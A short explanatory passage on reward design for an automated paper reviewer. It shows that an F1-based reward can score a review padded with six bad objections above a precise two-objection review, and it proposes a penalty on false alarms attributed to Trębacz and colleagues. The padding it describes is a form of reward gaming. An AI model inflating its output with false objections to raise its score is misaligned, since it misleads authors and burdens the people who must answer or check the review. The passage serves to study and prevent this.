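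Rewarding a reviewer by its F1 score doesn't train it to report only real faults. Suppose a paper has six objections on its reference list. If a review makes only two of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. If a review makes all six and adds six bad ones, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The second review might suit an editor with time to check twelve objections. When an author has to answer all of them, a better guide for the reward is Trębacz and colleagues' formula, which penalizes each false alarm.
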